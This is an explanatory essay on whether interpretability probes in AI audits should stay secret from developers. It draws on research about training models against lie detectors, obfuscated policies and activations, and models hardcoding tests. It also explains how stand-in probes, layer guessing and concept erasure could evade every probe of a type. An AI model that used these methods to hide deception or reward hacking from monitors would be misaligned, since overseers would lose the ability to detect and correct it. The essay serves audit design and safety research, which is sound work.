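# Keeping interpretability audit probes secret from inspected AI developers

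## What a probe audit is and which parts of it could be secret

A probe audit is a proposed method of checking a trained AI model against an agreed rule. Auditors examine both the numbers the model computes internally and the text it produces. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses those internal numbers to predict, for example, whether the model is deceiving its user or helping with a forbidden weapons task. In the international version, a state or a company on its territory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. Outside inspectors check the model against norms that governments have negotiated.

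An AI developer can change what a probe measures, because the developer trains the model. This makes probe audits different from nuclear inspection, the usual comparison, where an enrichment plant operator who knows how a radiation detector works can hide uranium from it but cannot change what uranium emits. A developer that knows the probe's design may be able to train the model until the probe raises no alarm while the forbidden behaviour continues. Inspectors therefore have a reason to keep the design confidential, but opinions differ on how far that helps. Some people hold that probes must stay secret because a probe the developer knows stops working. Others reply that the developer can guess the design anyway, or that inspectors should choose or train the probe only after the developer has handed in the weights. Some also think an inspected state should be able to see the methods used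 on it.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer and written h below. Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights Meta has published, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so it computes about 330 million of these numbers for a 500-token answer. A probe typically uses the activations from a single layer.

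The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w·h + b

Here w is the list of the probe's weights, b is the constant and z is the score. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.2. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and z measures how far along that direction h lies. Changing the activation at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Because a linear probe measures only this one direction, it takes little compute but covers very little of what goes on in the model.

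Finding w and b requires a concept dataset, a set of texts labelled as having or lacking the property. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe training probes at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They run each text through the model, record the activations at a layer near the middle, convert the probe's score into a probability and adjust the probe to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The model's own weights do not change. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler method, with no optimisation, for a different concept, whether a text looks like a test or like real use. It subtracts the average activation over the real-use examples from the average over the test examples and uses the difference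 as the direction.

A probe scores each token in a response, but an audit needs one score for the whole response, so the probe also needs a rule for combining the token scores. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six such rules on Llama-3.3-70B. Using only the last token's score consistently worked badly, and the rules that used every token, including the plain average, worked best. In long texts, however, averaging can hide a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless tokens. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs with a rule that uses the highest token score.

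Two more elaborate designs come up often. An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) puts the activation through one or more extra layers, with a step between them that replaces negative numbers by zero, before it computes the score. Its boundary between alarm and no alarm can therefore bend, and it can pick up combinations, such as one feature being high only when another is low, that no single direction captures. An attention probe learns two lists of weights, a query q and a value v. The query decides how much each token counts and the value decides what it contributes:

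z = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The share aⱼ depends on the activation itself, so the probe can give more weight to a few informative tokens, whereas a plain average weights every token equally. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also evaluates two other families of probes. One compares an activation with the average activation of each class. The other uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to convert activations into a longer list of more interpretable features, then trains a linear probe on the few features that differ most between the classes.

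### False alarms and missed cases

To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Suppose a probe flags 10 of 1,000 responses that inspectors know to be innocent, which is a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also flags 150 of 200 responses that violate the norm, which is a detection rate of 75%. Neither rate is very informative without the other, because lowering the threshold raises both.

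How useful these two rates are depends on how common violations are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are violations. The probe catches 75 of them but also flags about 1,000 of the others, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. This is less of a problem in an audit, because inspectors are judging the model and not each response. If they trust the 1% figure, they expect about 10 alarms in 1,000 responses to ordinary requests. Twenty would be more than three standard deviations above that, and they could conclude that something is wrong with the model before they know which alarms are real. But they need good reason to trust the 1% figure, since a rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs carried over poorly to long ones.

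The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language model they tested on the same task detected 55%, but used far more computation. They concluded that a probe of this quality could serve as a first filter but could not be used alone where false alarms have direct consequences. Google has since put probes into the Gemini models that its customers use, and Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by using the probe's result in clear cases and sending the rest, fewer than one in ten, to a language model. An inspectorate would presumably also treat an alarm as grounds for a closer look. Its results could differ, though, because both teams were looking for dangerous requests from users, on models whose developers had no reason to want the probe to fail.

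### Why inspectors would want to look inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why inspectors need to do more than question a model and read its answers. It distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also examine weights and activations and retrain the model. Grey-box access falls in between. Behavioural tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. They also depend on what the tester thinks to try. And a developer who knows something about the tests can change the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

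Their example of what a probe might add concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Comparing its answers to the two groups can reveal instances of this, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model treats them alike. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to, since a model can hardly adjust its answers to something it does not represent.

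The inference is weaker than it looks, because it requires that no classifier succeed and an auditor will have tried only a few. A linear probe may find nothing because the information is absent, or because the model encodes it in a form the probe cannot detect. The second possibility is a technical nuisance in an ordinary audit, but a developer who trains a model to pass the audit is trying to bring it about. A probe that succeeds shows that the information is present, but not whether the model acts on it. Casper and colleagues themselves describe these methods as imperfect and still under study. Probes are best understood as a second kind of evidence, which a developer who wants to cheat would also have to defeat.

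In December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access to AI models, and deeper access remained "highly limited", according to a survey in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The second would let auditors use some model internals to check whether a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Full white-box access begins at the third. The fourth, called "treaty-grade", involves continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced visits, and is meant to hold up even if the audited party is actively trying to deceive. Brundage and colleagues judged the fourth level infeasible at the time of writing, but thought it might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

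### Whether anyone has the power to inspect

No international body appears to have the authority to carry out an audit like this. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wrote in July that no multilateral organisation had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, but they are national bodies and work by voluntary agreement with the companies. Accascina proposes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as the model. Casper and colleagues note that it employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who work on site.

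Twenty-two political leaders asked UN members on 21 September 2026 to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their statement was not binding and set up no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. About 400 scientists asked for an international oversight body on 13 October, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the idea of an international agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). In December, Trager (2026) saw little hope for now of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing on the pace of AI development, and proposed an international standards body as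 the realistic step, in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Perhaps the nearest thing to a legal power of inspection is Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. That power falls well short of a right to examine a rival state's model.

So both the inspectors and the norms are hypothetical. Arms control suggests what the bargaining over them would be like. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Each government was weighing how much doubt it could accept against how much an inspector might learn beyond what he came to check, and neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed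 that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection. Probes would be intrusive in the same way, because activations can help an outsider reconstruct a model that was very expensive to train.

### What inspectors could keep confidential

A developer that gives outside inspectors access to its weights will want to monitor what they do, and the inspectors will not want to be monitored. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. They list test datasets, methods and metrics as things evaluators want to keep private. They find that most proposals for secure auditing protect the developer's privacy but not the evaluator's, and that some require the developer to read and approve the audit code.

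That list can be more specific for a probe. The norm cannot be secret, since the inspected state helped to negotiate it, so the developer always knows roughly which property the probe is meant to detect. Only the design could be secret: the concept dataset, the layers, the architecture, the threshold, the random seed and the date.

The concept dataset is probably the most valuable of these. A developer already has the model, so if it also gets the labelled examples and knows the layer and the type of probe, it can repeat the training and get nearly the same w and b as the inspectors. With the difference-of-averages recipe it gets exactly the same direction, because the calculation has no randomness. Even without the other details, the developer can learn from the examples what the inspectors count as a violation and which neighbouring cases they included. A useful dataset can be small. McKenzie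 and colleagues noticeably improved their probes by adding 32 examples from the setting where the probes would be used. Inspectors could write that many by hand and keep them secret.

A developer that learns which layer a probe targets can concentrate on changing the activations there and leave the rest of the model as it was, which is less work and less likely to damage the model's general abilities. Even if the layer stays secret, the number of possible probes is modest. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained 480 probes for one concept, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, then kept only the best performer from each dataset. That is far fewer possibilities than a cryptographic key has, and a developer with the datasets could train all 480 probes itself.

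A developer who knows the probe's architecture knows what sort of evidence it can use. A linear probe uses only one direction at its layer, so it may miss a property encoded in a more complicated way. The rule for combining tokens also matters, for the reason given earlier about short passages in long texts. But the architecture alone is not enough to reproduce the probe. A developer who knows only that inspectors use an attention probe knows what kind of copy to build, but not what examples the inspectors used.

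The threshold alone is almost useless to the developer, because it is a number on a scale the developer cannot see. A developer that also has the probe knows how far scores have to fall and can stop there. Without the threshold, it would have to leave a safety margin, which might reduce the model's performance. Knowing the pass mark of the whole audit helps the developer in a similar way. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer that knows which error rate the evaluators will look at can improve that one while letting the others get worse.

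How much the random seed matters depends on the probe. The seed sets the values from which training starts, and different starting values usually produce about the same linear probe but different non-linear ones. Kramár and colleagues saw enough variation among non-linear probes that they trained many and kept the best. A developer without the seed could therefore train a similar non-linear probe but could not be sure that it matched the inspectors' probe exactly. If inspectors also choose layers or examples at random, the seed determines those choices, so a developer who has both the seed and the procedure can reproduce the entire selection in advance.

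The date of an inspection could also be secret, though it has nothing to do with how the probe works. A developer who knows when inspectors will come can have a compliant model ready for them and run another one the rest of the year. Volkswagen did something similar with cars. Its software recognised the official emissions test from steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and adjusted the exhaust controls accordingly. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to argue for keeping test procedures private, and add that cheating would be easier for an AI developer. Volkswagen had to detect the test in cars that other people owned, whereas an AI developer usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout. Unannounced visits solve part of this problem, and Brundage and colleagues include them in their highest level of assurance.

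### Leaks and guesses

A developer can learn about a probe in two ways, and secrecy affects them very differently. The first is a leak, in which the developer obtains the actual design. This can happen if an inspector talks, someone steals a file, or the developer records what happens when the probe runs on the developer's own machines. The last route is the most awkward because outside evaluators now commonly work through an interface that the developer hosts, and they have only the developer's word that it keeps no logs. The countermeasures are the usual ones from information security, and some proposals would also run the probe in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read.

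A developer can anticipate a probe without any security breach. It can reason about what competent inspectors would do, train a stand-in probe of its own and work against that. The norm is public, and McKenzie and colleagues have published their code, their training examples and the procedure they used to generate those examples with a language model. They picked layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, a routine comparison that any developer can repeat on its own model, and the Google team also chose a layer near the middle. Even perfect security around the inspectors' files would not prevent this kind of anticipation. Only a design that differs in some relevant way from the obvious one would help, and experiments would have to show how different it must be.

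In both cases the adversary is a developer who deliberately trains a model to pass the audit. A model might also conceal things without anyone intending it, for example by underperforming when the input looks like a test. Probes are one of the tools auditors would use to look for this, but the secrecy problem is different because the model has no copy of the inspectors' dataset and no engineers to train stand-ins for their probes. A developer may have both, along with the weights and as much time as it likes before the inspection.

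## The view that probes must stay secret because known probes stop working

The case for keeping probes secret begins with the point that passing an audit counts in a model's favour only if a model that broke the norm would probably have failed. Suppose inspectors believe before the audit that one in five submitted models breaks the norm, and that the audit passes 95% of compliant models but only 10% of the others. Violators that pass then make up 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of all submissions, and compliant models that pass make up 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The chance that a passing model breaks the norm is therefore 2/78, or about 2.6%. Now suppose the developers of the violating models obtain the probe and train against it until 95% of those models pass too. The chance that a passing model breaks the norm is then 20%, the same as before the audit, so inspectors learn nothing from a pass.

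In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", an observation now known as Goodhart's law. A deception probe relies on such a pattern, because it measures a direction in the activations that correlates with deception in models that nobody has trained against the probe. The correlation need not hold once a developer starts rewarding low probe scores, since this rewards any change that lowers them, whether or not the model becomes honest.

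*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Inspectors worry most about the adversarial mechanism, in which someone who wants the forbidden behaviour games the measure to keep it. But a probe can also fail without bad faith. Its scores never match the property perfectly, so a developer that picks the lowest-scoring of many candidate models will partly be picking models on which the probe makes mistakes (the regressional mechanism). Strong optimisation can also push a model into a region where nobody has checked that the scores still track the property (the extremal one). An honest developer that got hold of the inspectors' probe and added it to training, hoping for a better model, could therefore make the probe unreliable. One argument for secrecy is that it guards against this as well as against cheating.

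### What evaluators want to protect

Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for keeping test data private. First, if test items end up in the training data, the test no longer shows how the model handles cases it has not seen. Second, some test sets, such as those on cyberattacks, contain material that would be dangerous if it leaked. They extend the first concern to methods and metrics, which a developer can also optimize for. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the same complaint about public AI benchmarks, where training on leaked items or reporting only the good results makes scores a less reliable measure of ability.

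Benchmark makers already keep test questions secret for this reason. The ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of reasoning puzzles, has a fully private test set, but its makers tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set because using the company's interface could have exposed the questions.

Both reasons also apply to probes, though not in quite the same way. A benchmark question stops being a useful test once the model has learned the answer, whereas a leaked concept dataset is harmful mainly because it lets the developer rebuild the probe. An accidental leak into ordinary training data would therefore probably matter less than a leak to the developer's engineers. The second reason would apply even if every developer were honest, because a probe for forbidden weapons work needs labelled examples of that work, which inspectors would have to keep secret.

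### The Volkswagen case

Bucknall and colleagues' main historical example is the Volkswagen software that recognised the official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the test, confirms the basic account in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On 18 September 2015 the agency issued a notice of violation covering the company's 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. A second notice in November covered 3.0-litre models that emitted up to nine times the limit. The case eventually involved about 590,000 vehicles, and in January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

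The motive came from an ordinary engineering trade-off. The Congressional Research Service explained at the time that adjusting a diesel engine for better fuel economy raises its nitrogen oxide emissions. A developer would face a similar temptation if its model worked better when the model broke a norm.

Bucknall and colleagues write that it is "not unreasonable to hypothesise" that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software without knowing the emissions test so precisely, though they accept that there were good reasons to publish the procedure. The EPA itself moved towards secrecy within a week. In a letter dated 25 September, Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard cycles, under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use. Cook (2015), in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*,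 reported for ABC News that Chris Grundler, who headed the agency's transportation and air quality office, would not describe the new tests. Grundler said of the carmakers: "They don't need to know." The agency withheld only the details of the tests, while its power to run them and the emissions limit stayed public. Advocates of secret probes propose roughly the same division.

But road testing, not secrecy, caught Volkswagen. *EPA To Change Diesel Tests* (Krisher and Daly, 2015) reports that researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on the road, and that critics had called the EPA's own procedures predictable and outdated. Road testing worked because the cars were driven normally, so the software had no test to recognise.

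The Volkswagen case, like nuclear inspection, is an imperfect comparison for probes because the measuring instruments kept working. Volkswagen exploited knowledge of when and under what conditions they would be used. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping inspection dates and test prompts confidential, but weaker evidence for keeping the probe itself secret. The relevant evidence on that question comes from experiments in which researchers trained language models with a detector in the loop.

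### When training with a detector produces honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, studied what happens when a developer uses a lie detector during training to try to make a model honest. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and two answers, one true and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the log shows that the app had recommended unsuitable content to children.

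The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a linear detector on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Simulated labellers then compared the two answers in each remaining example. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2, so the labellers preferred a missed lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The model's best strategy was therefore to lie without being caught, and the experiment tested whether training would produce that strategy.

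How often the models lied depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. Cundy and Gleave first used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, the resulting models lied in more than 85% of their answers. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in only 8%. They then tried DPO, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers without letting it try out its own. Deception stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. They attribute the difference to GRPO showing the model which of its own attempts got past the detector, whereas DPO gives it little chance to find out.

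A third factor was how far training could pull the model away from its starting point. GRPO maximises

J = R − β·D

where R is the reward and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference, which in this experiment was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At very small values the answers also became odd, and every one followed the same stiff template, which opened with a note about responding with caution. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference.

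A detector used in training does not always stop working, so the simplest version of the secrecy argument is too strong. But inspectors still have a problem, because the developer controls most of the conditions that favoured honesty, including the training method and β. Cundy and Gleave advise developers who want an honest model to use a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, avoid methods that encourage exploration and stay close to a trusted model. A developer that wants to cheat can do the opposite.

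Cundy and Gleave examined a GRPO model that had trained against a detector with a 57% detection rate and lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of its lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers, because training gave the model no incentive to lower scores that already avoided detection. An inspector with the same detector and a stricter, undisclosed threshold could have caught many of these lies, but with more false alarms. Keeping the threshold secret is therefore more useful than it might seem, although a developer that expected a stricter threshold could aim for lower scores. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping some monitoring out of the training loop to check whether the model has adapted to the monitoring used in training.

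Their experiment used one dataset and simplified labellers, and they do not claim that models would stop being honest at exactly the same detection rate elsewhere. It also did not test whether a model could evade the detector by changing its own activations, which matters a great deal for an audit. The detector always read the original model's activations as that model processed the trained model's answers, so the trained model could evade it only by writing differently.

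### The Obfuscation Atlas

A later FAR.AI project, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), removed that restriction and used a more natural temptation. It gave models short programming tasks and showed them a test that each program had to pass. One task asks for a function that adds up the cubes of the first n odd numbers, and its test checks that the answer for n = 2 is 28. An honest solution computes n²(2n² − 1). A dishonest one returns 28 for every n, which passes the test and earns the full reward. The researchers withheld other tests to check which programs really worked.

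Taufeeque and colleagues trained their linear probe in a different setting, ordinary conversation. They took true and false statements, such as "the sky is blue" and "the sky is green", and added a question asking whether the response had been truthful, with the answer "Yes" already filled in. The probe learned to tell the honest "Yes" from the lying one. Even before any reinforcement learning, it could also separate honest programs from hardcoded ones well. The training objective then combined the reward for passing the test, a penalty based on the probe's score and a KL term like the one above. This time the probe took the activations of the model in training as input.

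Some models stayed honest. Others hardcoded answers and were flagged by the probe, an outcome the researchers call blatant deception. The rest evaded the probe in one of two ways. With an obfuscated policy, the model writes text that the probe is less likely to flag. With obfuscated activations, the probe would still flag the text if the original model processed it, but the trained model's internal numbers have changed so that the probe no longer does. To tell these apart, the researchers ran the same text through the original model and applied the probe there. If the probe flagged it, the activations had changed. Inspectors could use the same check, but only if the developer also gave them an earlier version of the model.

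The obfuscated policies were often crude. One Gemma model wrote a function that always returned 0, followed by congratulations that included a score of 100 and a smiley. A larger Gemma model wrote that returning the expected value directly was common practice. A Llama model described its function as a hack to pass a single test and submitted it anyway. The researchers call this last case "strategic honesty" and count it as an obfuscated policy, though an inspector might reasonably not call it deception. If the norm forbids gaming tests and the probe detects lying, a model can break the norm without lying, so the probe has nothing to detect.

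The results give some support to both sides of the secrecy debate. The probe penalty encouraged obfuscated policies, in which models learned to write text that got past the detector. But a strong enough penalty combined with a strong enough KL term produced honest models, and did so reliably at a KL coefficient of 0.1. Those models performed about as well as models trained without the incentive to hardcode. The penalty did not lead models to disguise their activations. Taufeeque and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this from policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO. These methods make a sampled text more or less likely according to the reward it earned, so they chiefly change which texts the model writes.

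They conclude that obfuscated activations may not be a big worry when a developer uses reinforcement learning in this way. This is less reassuring for an inspectorate than for a company that wants to train with probes, because a developer set on cheating could use other methods. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that deliberate attacks can defeat known monitors of activations, that some probe architectures resist better than others, and that evasion reduced the model's performance on a complex task.

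### Secret probes can go stale

In the coding experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a model's internal representations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without the penalty. Training on the task alone made some deceptive outputs stop triggering the probe.

Jayabahu (2026) reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that after reinforcement learning that never optimised against the probe, average AUC across four models fell to 0.376 on examples from outside the training domain. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the damage varied a lot.

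A probe can lose accuracy even if it stays secret, because further training changes the model. Suppose inspectors fit a probe to a model in January and keep it secret. The developer, unaware of the probe, spends the next eight months training the model to write better code. When the inspectors return in September, the probe may have lost much of its accuracy, although nobody leaked it or tried to evade it. Goodhart's law doesn't quite cover this case, because the model changed without anyone trying to influence the probe's results. Inspectors could retrain the probe on the new version, but then they would be relying on retraining and not on secrecy alone.

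Drift does not always do this much harm, and an old probe can keep working even after a model has become mostly dishonest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for answering that the statement followed, even without a valid proof. It was rewarded for the opposite answer only if it also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. When the fixed reward was too large, the model learned to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov counted honesty as collapsed once the model answered honestly on at most 20% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. On the simpler version of the task, a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the activations after that collapse.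 The result doesn't contradict the coding experiments, because the task was narrow and the probe measured the truth of a statement, not deception.

A poor score can also come from a flaw in the probe's training data. Jayabahu set up a game in which a model learns a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the expected answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations may learn to track the expected answer instead of the truth. In a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, such a probe reached an average AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations, which looks as if the model's representation of the truth had reversed. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, though they also had about twice as many training examples. The game also stated the bit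 in the prompt, so the model never had to work it out. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this flaw explains the earlier failures. But inspectors who trained a deception probe only on cooperative conversations could make the same mistake, and hiding the dataset from the developer would not correct it.

### Whether secrecy is enough

The experiments support the claim that disclosure can do harm. A developer who has the probe can train a model until its score looks good, and under some conditions the forbidden behaviour survives. But secret probes can fail too, because drift or badly chosen examples can ruin them, and a developer may still guess the design and train against a substitute.

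The loss of performance that Bailey and colleagues found suggests a more modest case for secrecy. A developer that knows the probe can look for the way past it that reduces performance least. One that doesn't know it would have to guard against a range of possible probes, and if each precaution reduces performance somewhat, the total loss might be large enough to make cheating unattractive. This is plausible, but they found the loss on one complex task, and their result doesn't show how it would grow with the number of probes a developer had to consider.

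A direct test of whether secrecy helps would compare two developers who want to keep the same forbidden behaviour. One would train against the inspectors' actual probe and the other against its best guess at that probe. The inspectors would then score both models with the actual probe, and the extra violations they caught in the second model would measure the benefit of secrecy. The two FAR.AI studies mainly show what happens when the detector itself is part of the training, so they provide far more evidence about the first developer than about the second.

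## The view that a developer can anticipate a secret probe

Some people doubt that secrecy helps inspectors much, because a developer can train a stand-in probe and prepare its model against that. The stand-in need only be similar enough to the secret probe that changes to the model which lower the stand-in's score also lower the secret probe's.

Besides the public norm, the developer would have plenty of published work to draw on. To test the reliability of lie-detection probes, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt eight of them from earlier papers. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training examples. Suitable examples are often public too. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes harmfulness probes fitted to 1,500 responses from BeaverTails, an existing collection. Its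 honesty probes used Liars' Bench, a dataset of lies and honest answers from several openly available models. The code for both is public.

### Which parts of the design a developer could guess

The layer that a secret probe reads is probably the easiest part of its design for a developer to anticipate. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The best layer ranged from the 12th to the 18th, depending on the model and dataset, but nearby layers did almost as well. Always using the middle layer reduced the average AUC only from 0.952 to 0.941. Scoring every layer on 5,000 examples took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, so a developer could train a stand-in for the secret probe at every layer with little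 computation.

Inspectors want an accurate probe, so its architecture is fairly predictable. In the same experiments, a small neural network and a linear probe never differed by more than 0.002 in AUC, and the more elaborate designs that Lee and colleagues tried did worse. Inspectors could pick an unusual architecture, but they might then catch fewer violations. The best architecture could be different for deception than for hallucination, and the earlier results on long texts suggest that the best rule for combining token scores depends on the material.

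A developer can also estimate roughly where the threshold will fall if it expects inspectors to accept a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

The inspection date is harder to guess, since neither the model nor the literature contains any clue to it. But a developer that has trained its only model to pass doesn't need to know the date.

That leaves the concept dataset and the random seed. The developer knows the topic of the inspectors' examples but not the examples themselves, so how well it can guess the probe depends on how much a probe changes when the examples change.

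### How close a guess has to be

The effect of an imperfect guess is easy to calculate for linear probes whose directions have length one. Let u be the secret probe's direction and v the stand-in's. Their cosine, c = u·v, is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the activation moves from h to h − s·v. The stand-in's score falls by s, because v·v = 1, and the secret probe's score falls by

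u·(s·v) = c·s

If c = 0.8, a change that lowers the stand-in's score by 5 lowers the secret score by 4. The developer can make up for its imperfect guess by moving the activation a quarter further.

A random direction would be almost useless to the developer. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activations in many smaller models, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4,096, or ±0.016. To lower the secret score by 4, the developer would have to move the activation by about 250 along a random direction, and half the time this would raise the score instead. A change of that size would probably ruin the model's answers.

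But two probes can have a low cosine and still behave alike. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on several kinds of text and tested each probe on the other kinds, using Llama-3.3-70B. The plain cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A weighted cosine explained 98%:

c_Σ = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

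Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so c_Σ is the correlation between the two probes' scores. The weighting matters because activations vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Ying and colleagues estimated that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Suppose an activation consisted of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the two probes had directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their plain cosine would be −0.28, but their scores would have a correlation of 0.97 because both depend mostly on the first number. A stand-in with a low plain cosine may therefore be a better guess at the secret probe than the cosine suggests, provided that training changes the model in directions where its activations already vary.

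### What a secret seed protects

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the system fell into enemy hands, as long as the key stayed secret. Security engineers still follow this principle, partly because a key is much easier to replace than a system. Inspectors who followed it would assume that developers knew their procedure, and would keep only a random seed secret. This would work only if different seeds produced materially different probes.

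Changing the random seed doesn't change many linear probes, because they are usually trained by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single best solution. If the seed also decides which examples the inspectors use, the difference may still be small. Lee and colleagues split one dataset, TruthfulQA, into two halves with different categories of question and calculated a difference-of-averages direction from each. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.85 in all three models, so a developer with one half would have had a close substitute for a probe built from the other.

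Directions from different datasets had cosines of only about 0.08 to 0.15, so a seed that chose among datasets would protect much more than one that chose examples within a dataset. But there would be few possible keys. Even the 480 probes in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* would make a key of only about 9 bits, while modern encryption commonly uses 128 or more. A developer also wouldn't need to find out which probe the inspectors had drawn if it could produce a model that passed all 480, though that might reduce the model's performance more than passing one would.

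### When every probe of a certain kind fails

Some mathematical results suggest that a model could escape every probe of a given type at once, so it wouldn't matter which one the inspectors had chosen. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved the main result for linear probes in *LEACE*. The average activation is the same for both classes exactly when no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which ignores the activation. This holds for convex losses, which include cross-entropy and most other penalties used to train probes.

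One direction of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a probe's average loss on the deceptive examples is at least the loss at its average score for them. For a linear probe, that average score is the score of the average activation. If the honest and deceptive examples have the same average activation, the probe therefore can't beat a constant guess, which gives every example the same score. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that if no linear probe beats a constant guess on cross-entropy, the two averages are equal.

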